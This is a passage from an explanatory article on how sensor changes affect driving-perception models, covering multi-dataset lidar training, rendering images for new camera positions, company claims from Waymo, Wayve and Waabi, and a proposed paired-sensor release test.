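A model trained on many sensors might learn to ignore their differences. Liu and colleagues suspected this was why models trained on BDD's varied cameras transferred well to Cityscapes. Developers can also simulate different sensors. *RAWild* generates virtual cameras from the measured colour sensitivities of 28 real ones, and varies their exposure, lighting colour and bit depth. These changes don't move objects in the image, so the original bounding boxes remain valid.

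In *MDT3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2023) trained lidar detectors on three of four public datasets and tested them on the one left out. The datasets were KITTI, ONCE, nuScenes and Waymo, whose main lidars have 64, 40, 32 and 64 beams. They shifted the point clouds to a common sensor height and discarded the reflection strengths, because each dataset encodes these differently. They also merged the datasets' object classes and drew equal numbers of scans from each dataset. To mix the data further, they copied objects between datasets, so that a car recorded by one lidar could appear on a street recorded by another.

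The table gives the mAP for CenterPoint.

| Dataset left out | Trained on the best single other dataset | Trained on all three others | Trained on the left-out dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 43.0 | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| ONCE | 28.8 | 38.2 | 60.2 |
| nuScenes | 7.2 | 11.0 | 18.4 |
| Waymo | 13.0 | 6.4 | 40.2 |

Mixed training helped on ONCE and nuScenes, but on Waymo it scored half as high as training on ONCE alone. With mixed training, PointRCNN gained at most 3 points over its best single dataset and did slightly worse on nuScenes. Mixed training always beat the average single dataset, which matters because a company couldn't know in advance which single dataset would suit an unseen sensor. In most cases, though, it scored far below training on data from the target sensor.

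Training on several datasets also contributed less by itself than the ONCE result suggests. Without the copied objects, the three-dataset model scored 28.6 on ONCE, about the same as a model trained only on Waymo. With longer training, it scored slightly higher than the Waymo model, 32.0 against 29.8. Adding the copied objects raised the score from 28.6 to 38.2. Soum-Fontez and colleagues don't test a single-dataset model with extra objects, so some of that gain may come from having more objects rather than from having objects recorded by different lidars.

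Results for individual classes on KITTI show how misleading an average can be:

| Trained on | Cars | Two-wheelers | Pedestrians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCE | 55.5 | 40.1 | 33.5 | 43.0 |
| Waymo | 11.6 | 43.6 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| ONCE, nuScenes and Waymo | 35.2 | 42.2 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| KITTI | 68.2 | 42.4 | 31.5 | 47.4 |

Adding nuScenes and Waymo to the ONCE training data changed average AP by about a point, but AP fell by 20 points for cars and rose by more than 14 for pedestrians. Car size probably explains much of the loss for cars, since cars in nuScenes and Waymo are much larger than those in KITTI. The cities and labelling rules also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a new lidar.

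More data can't resolve every difference between sensors. Identical images taken through different lenses can show objects at different distances, so a model trained on several lenses needs information about which one took each image. Rig3R, a model from the British driving-software developer Wayve, relies on such information to reconstruct a scene in three dimensions from several cameras. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, it uses the cameras' layout and calibration when they are available and infers them otherwise. Inferring them could help with an unfamiliar car, but a wrong estimate would misplace objects just as a wrong stored value does.

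### Old streets from new camera positions

A carmaker that has collected labelled recordings from an SUV may want to use them for a smaller car. Embacher and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, measured the effect of doing this with their simulated CamShift dataset, which records 850 scenes from both vehicles' camera positions. The small car's cameras are mounted 50 centimetres lower, and their layout is 90 centimetres shorter from front to rear and 20 centimetres narrower. The cameras are identical, so any loss in performance comes from their placement.

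The researchers then tried to remove the loss by neural rendering, which generates the pictures that the small car's cameras would have taken. It works in four steps:

1. For each scene, train a network on all the SUV's pictures. The network learns how opaque each point in space is and what it looks like. It treats moving objects separately, using their labelled 3D boxes.
2. Render the original SUV views and compare them with the real recordings, as a quality check.
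3. Render the scene from the small car's camera positions. For each pixel, the program follows a line of sight into the scene and combines the points along it, giving little weight to those hidden behind others.
4. Train the detector on the new pictures, with the existing 3D labels.

The table gives each detector's mAP on the small car's images. The last column is the share of the loss that rendering recovered.

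| Detector | Trained on small-car images | Trained on SUV images | Loss | Trained on rendered images | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 16.4 | 43.1 | 82% |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 28.7 | 35.1 | 70% |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 35.4 | 44.8 | 78% |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 12.5 | 29.5 | 1% |
| BEVFormer, single frame | 56.6 | 48.8 | 7.8 | 50.6 | 23% |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 10.3 | 52.1 | 13% |

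Moving the cameras by half a metre cut StreamPETR's score by two thirds. BEVFormer's score fell far less, probably because it uses the stored calibration to place the points where it collects image features, so those points move with the cameras. PETR and StreamPETR add position information to the image features and learn how to use it, apparently for only one camera layout. StreamPETR's average position error doubled from 0.61 to 1.22 metres, and training on rendered images reduced it to 0.63.

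BEVDet gained almost nothing, and a control experiment suggests why. Detectors trained on rendered SUV pictures were tested on the original SUV pictures, with the cameras in the same positions. BEVDet still fell from 44.2 to 24.6, while BEVFormer fell from 63.3 to 58.4. Rendered pictures contain artefacts and lack some detail, so training on them creates its own mismatch with the original pictures. For BEVDet, this mismatch seems to be about as large as the camera-position mismatch that rendering removes.

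Retraining can't recover everything either. Even when trained on the small car's own images, every detector did worse on that car than on the SUV, by 3.4 points on average. Parked cars hide more objects from lower cameras.

Neural rendering saves a company from collecting and labelling new recordings, but it takes about 1.5 hours of training per scene, so CamShift's 700 training scenes would take over 1,000 hours if processed one after another. The method also can't reliably show surfaces that the original cameras never recorded. Embacher and colleagues tested only new camera positions in simulated streets, although the method could imitate different lenses or resolutions. Rain, real lens flaws and a new image signal processor (ISP) remain untested.

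### What companies report

Waymo has made a much larger sensor change on real roads. Its sixth-generation robotaxi has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. The cameras use a new 17-megapixel image sensor, and Waymo redesigned the lidar.

When it introduced the system, Waymo (2024) said that experience from earlier hardware "drastically reduces the miles needed to train and validate" its models. By then the new sensors had covered thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. Waymo expected to start driverless operation in "about half the time", but didn't say what it was comparing this with. Eighteen months later, Waymo (2026) announced that it was starting driverless operation, at first with employees and their guests as passengers.

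This is good evidence that a company can move to new sensors without starting over. It doesn't show how well the old model worked on the new sensors, how many labelled recordings the retraining used, or whether any class of object became harder to detect. Waymo says the new cameras outperform the old ones, but even a better camera can produce images that differ from those the model was trained on.

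Wayve says its model's performance on a new type of vehicle improved eightfold in tests after training on 100 hours of data from that vehicle (Automotive World). EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* repeats the figure but doesn't give the measure, the starting level or the differences between the sensors. If the measure were distance between driver interventions, an eightfold improvement could mean going from 5 to 40 kilometres or from 500 to 4,000. The article also leaves out whether the model did as well on the new vehicle as on the old one. When it expanded from Britain to the United States, Wayve did report matching its British performance, after 500 hours of local data.

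*How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Wayve's chief executive, attributes such quick adaptation to training on data from several countries, vehicles and sensor layouts. That is plausible, and the recovery resembles the one Tanaka and colleagues measured when they moved a lidar detector from a taxi to a bus. But Wayve hasn't published a comparison with a model trained on only one layout.

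The truck developer Waabi (2026) makes the strongest claim. It moved its driving model from a Peterbilt truck to a Volvo with different sensors, without new recordings, simulated data or fine-tuning, and says the model drove well on motorways and city streets "from the very first mile".

This claim can be true even though another detector lost two thirds of its score when its cameras moved by half a metre. The Volvo's sensors may resemble the Peterbilt's, and Waabi may have trained its model to handle many layouts. A truck can also complete a route without an intervention while detecting some pedestrians later than before. Waabi doesn't give the distance driven, and a short drive without interventions is only weak evidence of a low intervention rate. After 300 miles without one, for example, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one per 100 miles.

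### A release test with paired recordings

Before a company releases a new sensor or ISP version, it can compare old and new data from the same scenes. For an ISP update, engineers can process stored RAW data with both versions, which gives exact pairs. This doesn't work if the update also changes the exposure, because the sensor would have collected a different amount of light. For a new camera or lidar, they can mount both sensors on one car, as close together as possible, and synchronise them. For a new vehicle, they can fix a second set of sensors to the old car in the new positions, as CamShift does in simulation. Embacher and colleagues found no public dataset of real streets recorded with two complete sets of cameras at different heights, so a company would have to make its own.

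Annotators should label each scene once, using all the sensors together. If they used only the new camera, a pedestrian it failed to record would get no label, and the test wouldn't count the miss.

Engineers then run the current model on both sets of recordings, using the car's confidence threshold, and count the objects it finds in each class and at each distance. The numbers below are invented to illustrate why this breakdown matters.

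| Class and distance | Labelled objects | Found with old sensor | Found with new sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, under 30 m | 6,000 | 5,880 | 5,910 |
| Cars, 30–60 m | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,760 |
| Pedestrians, under 30 m | 700 | 672 | 665 |
| Pedestrians, 30–60 m | 300 | 240 | 195 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,492 | 9,530 |

With the new sensor, the model finds only 65 per cent of distant pedestrians, down from 80 per cent, even though it finds slightly more objects overall (95.3 per cent, up from 94.9).

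Pairing also helps to separate a real loss from chance. Suppose the model finds 180 of the 300 distant pedestrians with both sensors, 60 only with the old one, 15 only with the new one and 45 with neither. The sensors' results differ only for the 60 and the 15. If the sensors were equally good, those two numbers would typically differ by about the square root of their sum, or 9. They differ by 45, so the loss is almost certainly real. This calculation requires 300 different pedestrians, because 300 frames of the same few people would repeat the same errors.

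Before it sees the results, the company should set the largest loss it will accept in each row. It also needs to compare false alarms and position errors, because a model can find more objects by reporting more boxes, and a misaligned sensor can put every box in the wrong place.

If a row fails, engineers can retrain the model on data from the new sensor and repeat the test on scenes kept out of that training. If the model now detects the distant pedestrians, the cause was training mismatch, and the company can release the retrained model with the new sensor. Engineers need to test the retrained model separately on the old sensor before releasing it to cars that keep that sensor, because retraining can reduce accuracy there, as it did with LiDAR Distillation. If the model still misses the pedestrians after careful retraining, the new sensor probably doesn't record them clearly enough. The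 company then has to improve the sensor or restrict the operational design domain (ODD), for instance to speeds from which the car can stop within 30 metres.
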